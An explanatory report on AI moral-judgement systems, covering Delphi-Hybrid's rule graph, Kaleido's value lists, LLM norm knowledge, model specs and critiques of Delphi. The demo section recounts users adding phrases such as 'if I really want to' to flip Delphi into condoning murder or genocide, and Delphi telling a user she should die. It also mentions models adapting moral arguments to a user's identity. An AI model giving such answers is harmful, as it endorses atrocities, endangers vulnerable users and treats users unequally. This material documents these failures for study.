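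A useful question must also be one that the user can answer. If a user describes asking a friend whether their attire suits an event, the question "What is the friend's opinion of your attire?" is relevant, but the user may not know the answer yet. *Asking What Matters*, which trains a model to ask about software tasks, rewards questions both for their relevance to the task and for whether users can realistically answer them. ClarifyDelphi doesn't reward answerability, since its answer model always supplies an answer.

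Even when the questions are good, Delphi's ordinary biases still affect its final judgement of the completed situation. A host system could avoid this by using ClarifyDelphi only to collect the missing facts and then passing them to a person. A helpline, for example, could have the system ask two questions before a counsellor reads the case.

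## Combining Delphi's judgements with written moral rules

The story generator, GALAD and ClarifyDelphi all use Delphi's verdict unchanged. In Delphi-Hybrid, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, Delphi's verdict on a query is one of several, and the others can override it.

The researchers built the system partly to correct errors like Delphi's answer that genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, by adding an explicit step for weighing one consideration against another. They also wanted to try the other half of reflective equilibrium, which uses general principles to correct people's shared judgements. Delphi's answers reflect some moral principles, but Fraser and colleagues found inconsistencies in them, so a developer who wants a rule to apply every time has to write it down separately.

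### From one query to eleven verdicts

The main published example is "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi labels discretionary. Delphi-Hybrid handles it as follows:

1. GPT-3 paraphrases the query, guided by three solved examples. A filter discards any paraphrase that differs too much in length, changes who does what to whom, or does not have the same meaning as the original.
2. A parser splits the query at linking words such as "because", "if", "when", "by" and "for". This gives a main event, "mass genocide", and a secondary one, "achieve a greater good".
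3. Delphi judges the query, each paraphrase and each part separately.
4. COMET, a model of everyday common sense, infers what probably surrounds the event, such as its causes and effects.
5. Written rules turn these inferences into further verdicts.
6. The program links verdicts that contradict each other, decides which to keep and takes a majority vote.

COMET, short for "commonsense transformers", is a language model trained on 1.33 million pieces of everyday knowledge. Given an event and a type of relation, it generates guesses about what the person wanted, what they needed beforehand or how others see them. For "kills a bear", its guesses include that the person wanted protection, needed a gun and seems brave. Delphi-Hybrid uses eleven types of relation and requests five guesses for each, so one event yields 55 guesses.

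The program then searches the inferences for words connected with moral rules, such as words about killing or pain, and counts them. The written rules use these counts. One rule labels an event discretionary if its inferences point more strongly to "protect consciousness" than to "do not kill", because a killing may be justified if it saves lives.

The table shows all the verdicts for the genocide query. The weights determine how hard each verdict is to remove.

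| What the verdict is about | Source | Class label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass genocide for greater good (the query) | Delphi | Discretionary | 3 |
| Mass genocide in the name of the greater good | Delphi | Bad | 3 |
| Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good | Delphi | Bad | 3 |
| Mass genocide | Delphi | Bad | 1 |
| Achieve a greater good | Delphi | Good | 1 |
| "Do not kill", two versions | Rule | Bad, bad | 1 each |
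| "Moral impartiality", two versions | Rule | Bad, bad | 1 each |
| "Moral valency", two versions | Rule | Bad, bad | 1 each |

Jiang and colleagues call the resulting structure a moral constraint graph. Its nodes are the verdicts, and its edges are the contradictions between them. For instance, the program draws an edge when two verdicts that express the same moral idea have different labels. In the other published example, "shooting a bear to save your child", one version of the rule about killing returns "bad" and another returns "discretionary". The program also checks for ideas that imply each other and for ideas that are in tension.

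### Gert's common morality

The rules come from Bernard Gert, a moral philosopher at Dartmouth College. Gert wanted to describe common morality, the system that most thoughtful people already use without stating it. In a review of Gert's book *Common Morality*, Stratton-Lake (2005) explains that the system starts from five basic harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Five of the ten rules forbid causing these harms directly. The other five forbid conduct that tends to cause them indirectly: do not deceive, keep your promises, do not cheat, obey the law and do your duty. The system also includes moral ideals, which encourage people to prevent harm but do not require it.

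Gert thought that breaking a moral rule is sometimes acceptable, and he proposed a two-step test for these exceptions. The first step is to establish the morally relevant facts. In *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, Gert (2011) mentions the relationship between the people involved, what the affected person wants and believes, whether the violation is intentional and whether there is an emergency. The second is to ask whether one would be willing for everyone to know that violations with the same features are allowed.

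The second step easily rules out the genocide in the query, because hardly anyone would want it to be public knowledge that mass killing is allowed whenever the killer expects a greater good to come of it. Delphi-Hybrid never compares a world that allows such killings with one that forbids them. It uses Gert's rules but replaces his test for exceptions with word counts and a vote. Gert meant the second step to secure impartiality, so the "moral impartiality" nodes may be an attempt at it, but word counts provide little information about impartiality.

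Delphi-Hybrid also gives every rule a weight of 1, so "keep your promises" counts as much as "do not kill". Gert's test ranks the harms and benefits at stake, and would normally treat a death as far worse than a broken promise.

### Choosing which verdicts to keep

The program decides which nodes to keep by maximising a score:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here wᵢ is the weight of node i, and xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps the node and 0 if it drops it. The first sum is the total weight of the nodes it keeps. The second sum has one term for each pair of conflicting nodes. If the program keeps both nodes, the right-hand side of the condition is 0, so xᵢⱼ must be 0 too. Otherwise, xᵢⱼ can be 1. The score rises by 1 for every conflicting pair that the program does not keep together.

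This is a maximum satisfiability (MAX-SAT) problem, in which the aim is to meet as many conditions as possible. Eleven nodes allow only 2,048 selections, so a computer could check them all almost instantly.

It follows from the formula when a single node should go. Suppose a node has weight w and conflicts with k of the nodes that the program is keeping. Dropping it loses w and gains k, so

change in score = k − w

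The program should drop the node if k, the number of retained nodes it conflicts with, is greater than its weight w. A rule or a part of the event has weight 1, so the program should drop it when it conflicts with two or more retained nodes. The query and its paraphrases each have weight 3, so the threshold for them is four. When k equals w, keeping the node and dropping it give the same score, so either choice is consistent with the formula.

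A smaller version of the genocide graph shows how this works, with only the query, the two paraphrases and the two versions of "do not kill". The only conflicts are assumed to be between the query's "discretionary" verdict and the four "bad" verdicts.

| Nodes dropped | Weight kept | Conflicts avoided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| The query | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| One version of "do not kill" | 10 | 1 | 11 |
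| Both versions of "do not kill" | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Both paraphrases | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Everything except the query | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The best choice is to drop the query's own verdict. The remaining four nodes all have the label "bad", so the final answer is "bad".

The margin is narrow. With only one version of "do not kill", the query would have three conflicts, and keeping or dropping it would give the same score of 10. The second version breaks the tie without adding a new moral idea. Jiang and colleagues note on the front page of the code repository that the number of nodes a principle produces depends on "engineering details", such as whether the program applies it to the whole event or to a part.

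The formula can also leave contradictions in place. If two paraphrases conflict only with each other, keeping both scores 6 and dropping one scores 3 + 1 = 4, so both stay and the contradiction is left to the vote.

### When the written rules lose

In the full genocide graph, nine of the eleven verdicts are "bad", so a majority vote would give the right answer without any optimisation. A vote among Delphi's verdicts on the three wordings of the query would also give it, because two of the three are "bad". The written rules were therefore not needed to correct the error in this example.

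The bear graph is similar. Five of its nine verdicts are "discretionary", three are "bad" and one is "good". The final answer is "discretionary", which is also what a simple vote would give.

The optimisation matters more when Delphi makes the same mistake about every wording. Suppose it had labelled the query and both paraphrases "discretionary", while the six rule nodes were still labelled "bad". If each rule node conflicted with each of Delphi's three verdicts, there would be 18 conflicts.

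| Choice | Weight kept | Conflicts avoided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all nine | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Drop Delphi's three verdicts | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Drop the six rule nodes | 9 | 18 | 27 |

When two groups conflict completely, the heavier one wins, so the program would drop the rules and answer "discretionary". A simple vote would have gone six to three for "bad". It would take ten rule nodes to overrule three consistent verdicts from Delphi, and adding Delphi's own verdict that "mass genocide" is bad would bring the opposition only to seven.

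This result depends on how many conflicts the program finds. If each rule node conflicted only with the original query, the program would drop the query's verdict and follow the rules. Although Jiang and colleagues describe the rules as a top-down constraint on Delphi, with these weights they are closer to advice that Delphi's judgements can outweigh. The rules can correct Delphi when it contradicts itself, but they may well be outweighed when it is consistently wrong, which is when a constraint would be most useful.

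A developer could change this by giving each of the six rule nodes a weight of 2, so that together they would outweigh Delphi by 12 to 9. Jiang and colleagues chose the present weights because they worked best on development data, which suggests that the rule nodes are often wrong and that giving them more weight would have lowered overall accuracy. An absolute ban on killing would be simpler still, but it would also forbid shooting the bear.

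### Better on hard queries, worse on ordinary ones

To test the system, the researchers collected morally charged queries from the public demonstration, choosing topics that are difficult for Delphi. Five annotators judged each query, and the majority decided the correct label. The researchers scored queries on which all five agreed separately from ambiguous ones. This distinction is useful for a host system because an error on a unanimous query contradicts all five annotators, while the correct label for an ambiguous query may depend on a single vote.

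When good and discretionary judgements were merged into one class, Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on the difficult queries and 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues call the gain "relatively sizeable" and the loss minimal, although the loss is more than half the gain.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the queries a host receives. If a share p of them are difficult, the hybrid gives more correct answers overall when

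3.7 × p > 2.0 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 35%. Few hosts would see so many queries about genocide and the like. But approving of genocide is a far worse mistake than misjudging table manners. If an error on a difficult query were ten times as serious, the hybrid would be the better choice whenever such queries made up more than about 5% of the total.

The repository describes the rule-based component as optional, so a developer could run it only on queries that mention violence or death and use Delphi alone for the rest. This would avoid most of the loss on ordinary queries. It would also save a good deal of computation, because the genocide example requires five judgements from Delphi as well as output from GPT-3 and COMET. GALAD's researchers had considered even one judgement per command too slow during play.

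The gain of 3.7 points may partly reflect how the researchers selected the test. If they favoured topics on which Delphi had given wrong answers, a different system that was no better overall would still tend to score higher, because its mistakes would be on other topics. A second set of difficult queries, chosen without reference to Delphi's answers, would give a fairer comparison.

The published comparison also tests only the complete hybrid against Delphi, so it doesn't show which component helped. The genocide graph suggests that paraphrasing may account for much of the improvement. One could test this by taking a vote among Delphi's judgements of several wordings of each query, without using parts, COMET or rules. If that version gained three points, there would be little reason to use the other components.

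The loss on the Norm Bank is easier to explain. Most of its queries are simple and Delphi already answers them well, while each extra node adds a chance of error. A harmless idiom such as "killing time" could be counted as a mention of killing. Splitting an event can also separate an action, such as shooting a bear, from the reason that justifies it.

### How much the graph explains

Jiang and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable in exchange for interpretability, the ability to see how the system reached its answer. With Delphi alone, a developer sees only that "mass genocide for greater good" is judged discretionary. With the graph, the developer can also see that Delphi judged both paraphrases negatively and achieving a greater good positively, and that the program overrode Delphi's judgement of the original wording. If a rule produces a bad answer, the developer can rewrite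 it without retraining Delphi.

This is a real improvement, but the explanation doesn't go very deep. Five of the eleven nodes are verdicts from Delphi, and the graph contains no reasons for them. The rule nodes have readable names like "do not kill", but each depends on the list of words that the program counts and on the sentences that COMET, another neural network, happened to generate as guesses about the event.

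The final answer also depends on many choices that have little to do with morality. The researchers had to decide how strictly to filter paraphrases, where to split a sentence, which words to count, how many versions of each rule to include and how much weight to give them. The cut-down graph shows that one such choice can change the verdict. Someone who disagreed with the system's answer might find that it depended on a duplicate node rather than on a moral principle they could dispute.

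The graph may be most useful to a host system as a warning. Jiang and colleagues point out that the graph itself can serve as the output when nobody needs a single verdict. A host could refer a query to a person whenever Delphi judges a paraphrase differently from the original wording. This check would have flagged the genocide query. It needs only Delphi and the paraphrases, so a developer could use it without building the rest of the system.

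### Who chooses the rules

Delphi-Hybrid requires someone to select moral principles, which the team had set out to avoid. In the 2022 revision, Jiang and colleagues wrote that imposing their own principles on a system was "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone". Three years later, they implemented ten of Gert's principles in Delphi-Hybrid.

The 2025 article states that using Gert's theory does not mean endorsing it. The experiment shows only that a framework of this kind can be added to Delphi, and other sets of rules would work too. The article also acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of the rules behind human moral judgement. Gert's theory is a sensible choice for this project because he tried to describe the morality people already share, which Delphi is designed to predict.

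The answer is good enough for a demonstration, but it does not help the developer of a host system, who has to pick a specific framework. Jiang and colleagues suggest that users could adapt the rules to their personal moral preferences. That would suit someone who wants a stricter assistant, but it would also let a fraudster delete the rule "do not deceive". The developer would still have to make a moral decision about which rules users may change.

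Critics writing for the Carnegie Council complained that the Delphi team had ignored two decades of work on "top-down" systems, which start from principles, and "bottom-up" ones, which learn from examples. That work includes arguments that a machine needs both. In the 2025 article, the team accepts this conclusion and cites some of the earlier work, so it now largely agrees with its critics on this point.

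Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit combine the two differently in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. They start from the philosophical view that an action is required, forbidden or permitted because of the reasons for and against it, which differ in strength, and they combine this view with machine learning and a formal theory of argument. They weight the reasons themselves, whereas Delphi-Hybrid's weights depend on where a verdict came from. Stratton-Lake makes a related comparison between Gert, whose rules are commands, and the philosopher W. D. Ross, whose principles state reasons for acting. Delphi-Hybrid uses Gert's commands rather as Ross would, as considerations that others can outweigh, but gives them all equal strength.

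Gert would probably also have objected to the final majority vote. He held that fully informed, impartial and rational people can disagree about questions such as abortion and physician-assisted suicide, partly because they rank the harms differently. After decades on a hospital ethics committee, he thought discussions went better when everyone accepted that more than one answer could be morally acceptable. Delphi-Hybrid can represent such a disagreement in its graph, but the vote then reduces it to one label.

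## From one verdict to many values

Kaleido, a model that appeared in 2023, before Delphi-Hybrid, lists the considerations that bear on an action and whether each counts for or against it, rather than reducing a disagreement to one label. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both the model and ValuePrism, the dataset it was trained on. Seven of the paper's thirteen researchers also co-wrote the 2025 article on Delphi.

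They start from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that can't all be reduced to one. Two people can agree on every fact about a lie told to protect a friend's feelings and still judge it differently, because one cares more about honesty and the other about friendship. A model trained on one label per action learns something like the average judgement, without the reasons behind it.

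Kaleido sorts considerations into three kinds. Values are things people cherish, such as happiness or justice. Rights are claims a person has against others, and duties are what a person owes to others or to society.

### Situations from Delphi's users

The researchers selected all 31,000 situations in ValuePrism from 1.3 million queries to Delphi's public demonstration. They removed questions by searching for keywords, and used a language model, Flan-T5, to remove queries that did not describe an action or had nothing to do with morality. Many queries were toxic or sexually explicit, so the researchers drew 95% of the situations from the milder ones.

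This procedure does not use Delphi's answers. Delphi's contribution to ValuePrism was an audience that typed in moral situations for free.

Visitors were often testing Delphi when they entered these queries, which Sorensen and colleagues call "real-life situations". The largest cluster, with 732 situations, is about stealing bread to relieve hunger, and 68 situations are about the trolley problem. Another 68 are about killing a bear and 64 about ignoring a phone call. Both are Delphi's own published examples, so visitors were probably trying variations on them. One situation is "Killing a potato to save a frog". Such queries are good for showing how values conflict, but they are a poor sample of the decisions people face at work or at home.

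For each situation, GPT-4 wrote a list of relevant values, rights and duties, explained each one in a sentence or two, and marked it as supporting the action, opposing it or possibly doing either. For driving 50 mph over the speed limit to get one's wife to a hospital, the list includes her right to healthcare (supports) and other people's right to safety (opposes). The full dataset has about 218,000 entries, or seven per situation. Generating it cost $1,043.80, roughly three cents per situation, and paying people to check a tenth of it cost $4,680.

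### What Kaleido returns

Kaleido is a version of Flan-T5 that the researchers fine-tuned on ValuePrism to do four things:

- Generation: propose a value, right or duty for a situation.
- Relevance: estimate how likely it is that a given consideration is relevant.
- Valence: give probabilities that it supports the action, opposes it or could do either.
- Explanation: write a sentence connecting the consideration to the action.

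The standard model has 3 billion parameters. In use, it generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance and removes near-duplicates.

The difference from Delphi shows up in a situation for which Sorensen and colleagues published Delphi's class label, "giving a man a fish".

| Source | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, judgement output | Giving a man a fish | Good |
| Delphi, agreement output | It's good to give a man a fish | Agree |
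| ValuePrism | Giving a man a fish | Compassion supports it, self-reliance opposes it |

The agreement answer is the one Delphi should give if it is consistent with its own judgement. The third row comes from the GPT-4 lists that Kaleido was trained to imitate, and it is the only row with the familiar objection that the man might be better off learning to fish.

Kaleido itself also attaches numbers to each consideration. The code repository for *Value Kaleidoscope* has this output for "biking to work instead of driving":

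| Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be environmentally responsible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right to choose how to travel | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Environmental sustainability (value) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Health and fitness (value) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right to a clean environment | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
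| Duty to obey traffic laws | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Convenience (value) | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Duty to promote health | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A host system that needs a verdict can still get one. The researchers multiply each consideration's relevance by its valence and add up the results:

verdict = Σ relevance × valence

For biking to work, this gives 5.37 for "supports", 0.74 for "opposes" and 1.81 for "either", or 68%, 9% and 23% of the total. A user who doesn't care about convenience can set its weight to zero, which is much more direct control than Delphi offers.

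The sum counts duplicates, a problem Delphi-Hybrid also had. Kaleido checks for near-duplicates only among considerations of the same kind, so concern for the environment appears here three times, as a duty, a value and a right, and health appears twice. Keeping only the first entry for each would reduce "supports" from 68% to 49% and raise "opposes" from 9% to 15%. The result would still favour biking, but in a closer case it could depend on how many ways there are to phrase the same concern.

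Sorensen and colleagues tested these verdicts on the judgement examples in the Norm Bank, without training Kaleido on any of the Norm Bank's labels. The table gives the percentage of labels that the verdicts matched. For the recalibrated scores, they fitted a simple statistical model that adjusts Kaleido's cutoffs between labels.

| Source of examples | Most common label | Kaleido | Kaleido, recalibrated | Delphi |
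|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 46.7 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 78.0 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 63.1 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS | 51.6 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.5 |

Delphi is far ahead, as expected on data like its training set. Kaleido does reasonably well on ETHICS and Moral Stories, where every action is either good or bad. On Social Chemistry, which has a middle label, it barely beats always giving the most common answer until recalibration adds 15 points. Kaleido seems to capture fairly well what counts for and against an action, but little of how Social Chemistry's workers distinguished good deeds from personal choices.

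The spread of the verdict may be more useful to a host than the verdict itself. The researchers measured this spread with entropy, which is zero when all the weight is on one label and highest when the weight is evenly divided. Entropy helped separate 680 ambiguous moral scenarios from 687 clear ones. It also helped separate Social Chemistry actions that workers expected less than half of people to agree on from those they expected almost everyone to agree on.

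Entropy can still mislead in individual cases. With the shares above, biking to work has an entropy of about 1.19 out of a possible 1.58, although it is hardly controversial. Much of that entropy comes from considerations like traffic laws, which could count for or against biking depending on the situation, and this is different from people disagreeing about it.

### Who rated the lists, and how

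Three crowdworkers checked the entries for each of about 3,000 situations. They judged whether each entry was a reasonable consideration, even if they did not agree with it. All three approved 91% of the entries and 87% of the valence labels. When asked to add anything missing, they did so only 0.35% of the time.

Individual workers approved 97% of the time. If they had chosen which entries to approve at random, all three would still have approved 0.97³, or 91%, of them, the same as the actual figure. The workers evidently thought most entries were fine, but they hardly agreed on which ones were not. The published agreement statistic is 0.04, where 0 means no better than chance, though Sorensen and colleagues point out that it tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are the same.

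The researchers also asked 613 people, all in the United States, whether they personally agreed with 683 entries about 100 situations. They recruited this group to include more people from minorities: of those whose race is listed, 168 were white, 115 Black, 61 Asian and 34 Hispanic. On average, participants agreed with 81% of the entries, but only 8% agreed that a tenant might owe a landlord a tip out of gratitude. Participants reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, although many wrote only "yes" or something that didn't fit the scheme.

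The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests. But they compared each group's average over all the entries, and opposite disagreements cancel out in an average, so the result is weaker evidence of common ground than it seems. All 19 liberals but 9 of 14 conservatives accepted a right-to-life objection to selling weapons to Saudi Arabia. Eight of 9 conservatives but 4 of 16 liberals accepted a personal-responsibility objection to giving people things for free. The researchers picked these as the most extreme cases, and the numbers are small, so some of the difference may be chance.

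### The comparison with GPT-4

For 200 new situations, two raters each compared Kaleido's list with one from GPT-4. The table shows how often each system beat GPT-4, whose lists averaged 7.0 entries.

| System | Preferred overall | Better coverage | More accurate | Entries per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido, 11 billion parameters | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% | 8.3 |
| Kaleido, 3 billion | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 8.2 |
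| The same, set to write longer lists | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% | 11.1 |
| The same, set to write shorter lists | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.5% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 8.0 |

It is surprising that Kaleido, the student model, beat its teacher, GPT-4, and the length of its lists probably explains part of the result. A stricter filter should make a list more accurate, but raters found the shorter lists much less accurate and the longer ones more accurate. They seem to have rewarded length even when asked about accuracy, and Kaleido's standard lists have about one more entry than GPT-4's. Length can't explain everything, because GPT-3.5 also wrote longer lists than GPT-4 and usually lost. Asking GPT-4 for eight entries instead of seven would have been a fairer test.

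The largest Kaleido model and GPT-4 perform about equally well on single entries. Raters accepted 94.8% of Kaleido's explanations and 94.7% of GPT-4's. They accepted 92.6% of Kaleido's valence labels and 93.1% of GPT-4's.

Kaleido's relevance scores are less reliable. They correlate at only about 0.3 with the share of people who found a consideration relevant. The model was not trained on people's relevance ratings. It learned to distinguish the entries GPT-4 had written for a situation from entries written for other situations, so a high score mainly means that GPT-4 might have mentioned the consideration.

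The parts of an entry can also contradict each other, as Delphi's class label and open-text answer sometimes do. For "gambling with my boss", Kaleido lists loyalty as opposing the action but gives the explanation that gambling together may show loyalty. Kaleido generates the explanation separately from the scores, so a host should not treat it as the reason for the scores.

A model that always looks for both sides might invent a defence of something indefensible. Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido on ten terrible actions, including genocide, and ten plainly good ones. It produced no supporting considerations for the terrible actions and no opposing ones for the good ones. But none of the terrible actions came with an excuse. "Performing genocide if it creates jobs", which Delphi approved, would be a harder test. Listing "economic well-being: supports" would be accurate in a sense, but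 it could lead to approval if the considerations were badly weighted.

### General models as a source of moral knowledge

A developer in 2026 would probably start with a general language model. GPT-4 did much worse than Delphi on the Norm Bank, but newer models do very well at a similar task.

Pontus Strimling, Simon Karlsson, Irina Vartanova and Kimmo Eriksson asked language models, and people in the United States, to rate how appropriate everyday behaviour is in 555 scenarios. *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives examples such as playing cards in church and flirting during a job interview. The researchers measured how far each rating was from the human average. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, came closer to that average than any human participant did.

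This comparison favours the models somewhat. The people gave their own opinions, so someone who has nothing against cards in church is scored as less accurate for answering honestly. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* describes a fairer comparison, in which 320 people estimated the American norm for the same number of scenarios. The six models tested still clearly beat the average person, and combining human and model estimates did better than using either alone.

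None of these studies repeats the Delphi comparison, because they use ratings of appropriateness on a scale instead of the Norm Bank's labels. The experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues comes closest, but it covered only agreement examples and used models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. The GPT-4 figure is therefore weak evidence that a specialised model still has the advantage.

Predicting people's average judgement is also easier than capturing how much they disagree. In the Moral Machine study, people from 230 countries and territories chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, larger models agree closely with people's overall preferences in these dilemmas but exaggerate them, giving almost fixed answers where people are divided. If 60% of people would spare one group and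 a model chooses that group every time, its answers match the majority view but don't reflect the other 40%. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists "limited variance" among the known weaknesses of models' moral judgements.

The same review mentions "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the user's apparent identity. Delphi can't do this unless the query mentions the user. A host built on a general model might therefore need to remove personal details before asking for a judgement, so that two users don't get different moral arguments about the same act.

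Evidence about other cultures is less encouraging, but also older. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' judgements with international surveys of moral attitudes. The models treated most topics as more acceptable, and more widely agreed on, than the surveys showed, and neither larger nor multilingual models did noticeably better. The models tested included GPT-2, from 2019, so the finding about size may not extend to current models. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still warned against mistaking agreement with a Western, English-speaking consensus for moral competence across cultures. Strimling and colleagues' results can't show whether models now do better across cultures, since all their participants were in the United States. Santy and colleagues' method, which compares a model with ratings from many groups, would be a sensible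 check before launching a product abroad.

A developer could also ask a general model for a list of considerations, since that is how the researchers made ValuePrism. Kaleido's advantages are that it runs on modest hardware, its weights don't change without notice, and it gives a number for every consideration. However, its creators intend it for research only, and users must apply for access.

### Values in writing

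The leading laboratories now also write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating judgement that it can apply in context. The company relies mainly on the second and wants Claude to understand the reasons for its behaviour, as a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the document in training to create examples and rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that the aim is good judgement in situations that a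 model's instructions don't cover. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

The Norm Bank records crowdworkers' judgements of other people's conduct, without a theory to explain them. Documents such as the Model Spec set out how a model itself should behave and give reasons, and a company decides what goes in them. Anyone can read a sentence in the Model Spec and object to it. Examples remain a weak point in both approaches. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases, much as the uncontroversial scenarios from ETHICS did little to prepare Delphi for hard ones.

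A model given written values still has to learn what people think. OpenAI's definition of care, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes following relevant social and professional norms. The definition doesn't list those norms, so a model has to learn in training that, for example, running a blender at 5am is rude.

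## Can a predictor of moral opinion avoid prescribing?

Delphi's answers read like moral judgements, such as "it's rude", but its developers ask people to treat them as reports of opinion. Critics have doubted since 2021 that this is possible. The question is more pressing when another AI system uses Delphi, because that system acts on the answer whether the developers meant it as a judgement or as a report.

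### The public demonstration

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) opened the public demonstration, "Ask Delphi", on 14 October 2021. The team intended it mainly for AI researchers, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, but it went viral and received three million different queries in a few weeks. By mid-2022 the total was over four million.

Many visitors were testing Delphi. *Can a machine learn morality?* (Metz, 2021) describes three questions from the psychologist Joseph Austerweil. Delphi's answer was negative for killing one person to save another, positive for killing one to save 100 others, and negative again for killing one to save 101. In the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan discuss the price of Christmas presents. Delphi labelled spending $15 million on presents for one's own children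 "okay" and gave a negative answer only at $15 billion. The first version also gave a negative answer for violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children.

Other visitors looked for phrases that would reverse a verdict. Adding "if I really want to" made Delphi condone all sorts of crimes, including murder, according to AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?*. It also judged genocide acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". More worryingly, when a software developer asked whether she should die so that she wouldn't burden her friends and family, Delphi answered that she should, Metz reports.

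AI2 responded by adding filters, updating the software several times and changing the page. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* found that Delphi now answered "It's wrong" to the question about genocide and happiness. By late November, answers began with "Delphi speculates" instead of the "Delphi says" used at launch. The page also called Delphi a research prototype and warned that its outputs "should not be used for advice for humans". Visitors had to tick three boxes accepting the terms before asking a question.

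The page had described Delphi as a model of "descriptive ethics" before most of these changes. In *Ask Delphi*, Downes (2021) quotes that phrase from the site on 17 October, three days after the launch. The phrase evidently did little to stop people from taking the answers as verdicts, perhaps because few visitors know the term.

"Speculates" doesn't help much either. "Delphi speculates: it's wrong" sounds like a hesitant opinion about right and wrong, but the uncertainty is about what people would say. "Most of our annotators would probably call this wrong" would have been clearer. AI2 (2021) also continued to use the looser description, presenting Delphi in its December newsletter as capable of "suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes".

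### Reporting a norm and reinforcing it

Zeerak Talat and five colleagues wrote the most detailed critique. Their preprint, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (November 2021), dealt only with Delphi. In the conference version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) extend the argument to any model that outputs moral judgements, and call such models unsafe however accurate they are.

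Their central claim is that a model like this prescribes whether or not its makers want it to. Calling an action wrong ranks it below the alternatives, and so states how things ought to be. A system that makes such statements for any input therefore creates and reinforces norms.

In the 2022 revision of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people for their moral views since 1981 and published the most common answers by country or region. The survey's researchers do not endorse those answers, and nobody thinks its purpose is to create norms. The team argues that Delphi's outputs can be read in the same way. Claiming that everyone should follow those outputs would require a further argument, which the team does not make.

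The reply is right that an answer need not be a prescription. An anthropologist can write "eating with the left hand is wrong here" without condemning anyone, and readers understand this from the context. But whether Delphi reinforces norms depends on its effect on people, not on the team's intentions.

Jiang and colleagues cite the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's finding that people are more inclined to call an action wrong if they think others generally avoid it. An accurate report of majority opinion can therefore strengthen that opinion, so the critics' claim about reinforcement would apply to any widely read survey, including the World Values Survey. The effect is probably larger for Delphi, though, because it gives users one answer about their own conduct, possibly just before they act, instead of a table of percentages.

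There is little evidence on how people receive such answers. Many visitors assumed that AI2 was building a new moral authority. Yejin Choi, who led the project, called this "an irrational response" and told GeekWire that people judge each other all the time without becoming authorities over one another. The Carnegie Council article raises a different worry, that users who don't try to trick the model may never find its flaws and so may be more inclined to trust it.

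However, Jiang and colleagues cite "People are averse to machines making moral decisions", a 2018 psychology paper by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray. People may well dislike a machine making moral decisions and still be swayed by its answers. The demonstration's logs record what visitors asked but not whether their views changed. An experiment could test whether the answers sway people by giving them the same verdict in two wordings, "it's wrong" and "most annotators would call this wrong", and comparing their own judgements before and after.

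### How far Delphi resembles a survey

Delphi mostly predicts what people would say about situations nobody has asked them about, so it is closer to a forecast based on a survey than to a survey, which records what people said. Talat and colleagues argue that a tool for describing moral views should be validated against established methods such as surveys, ethnographies and behavioural experiments. Santy and colleagues later made a similar comparison using volunteers' ratings, and found correlations that were respectable for a forecast but too low for Delphi to replace a survey.

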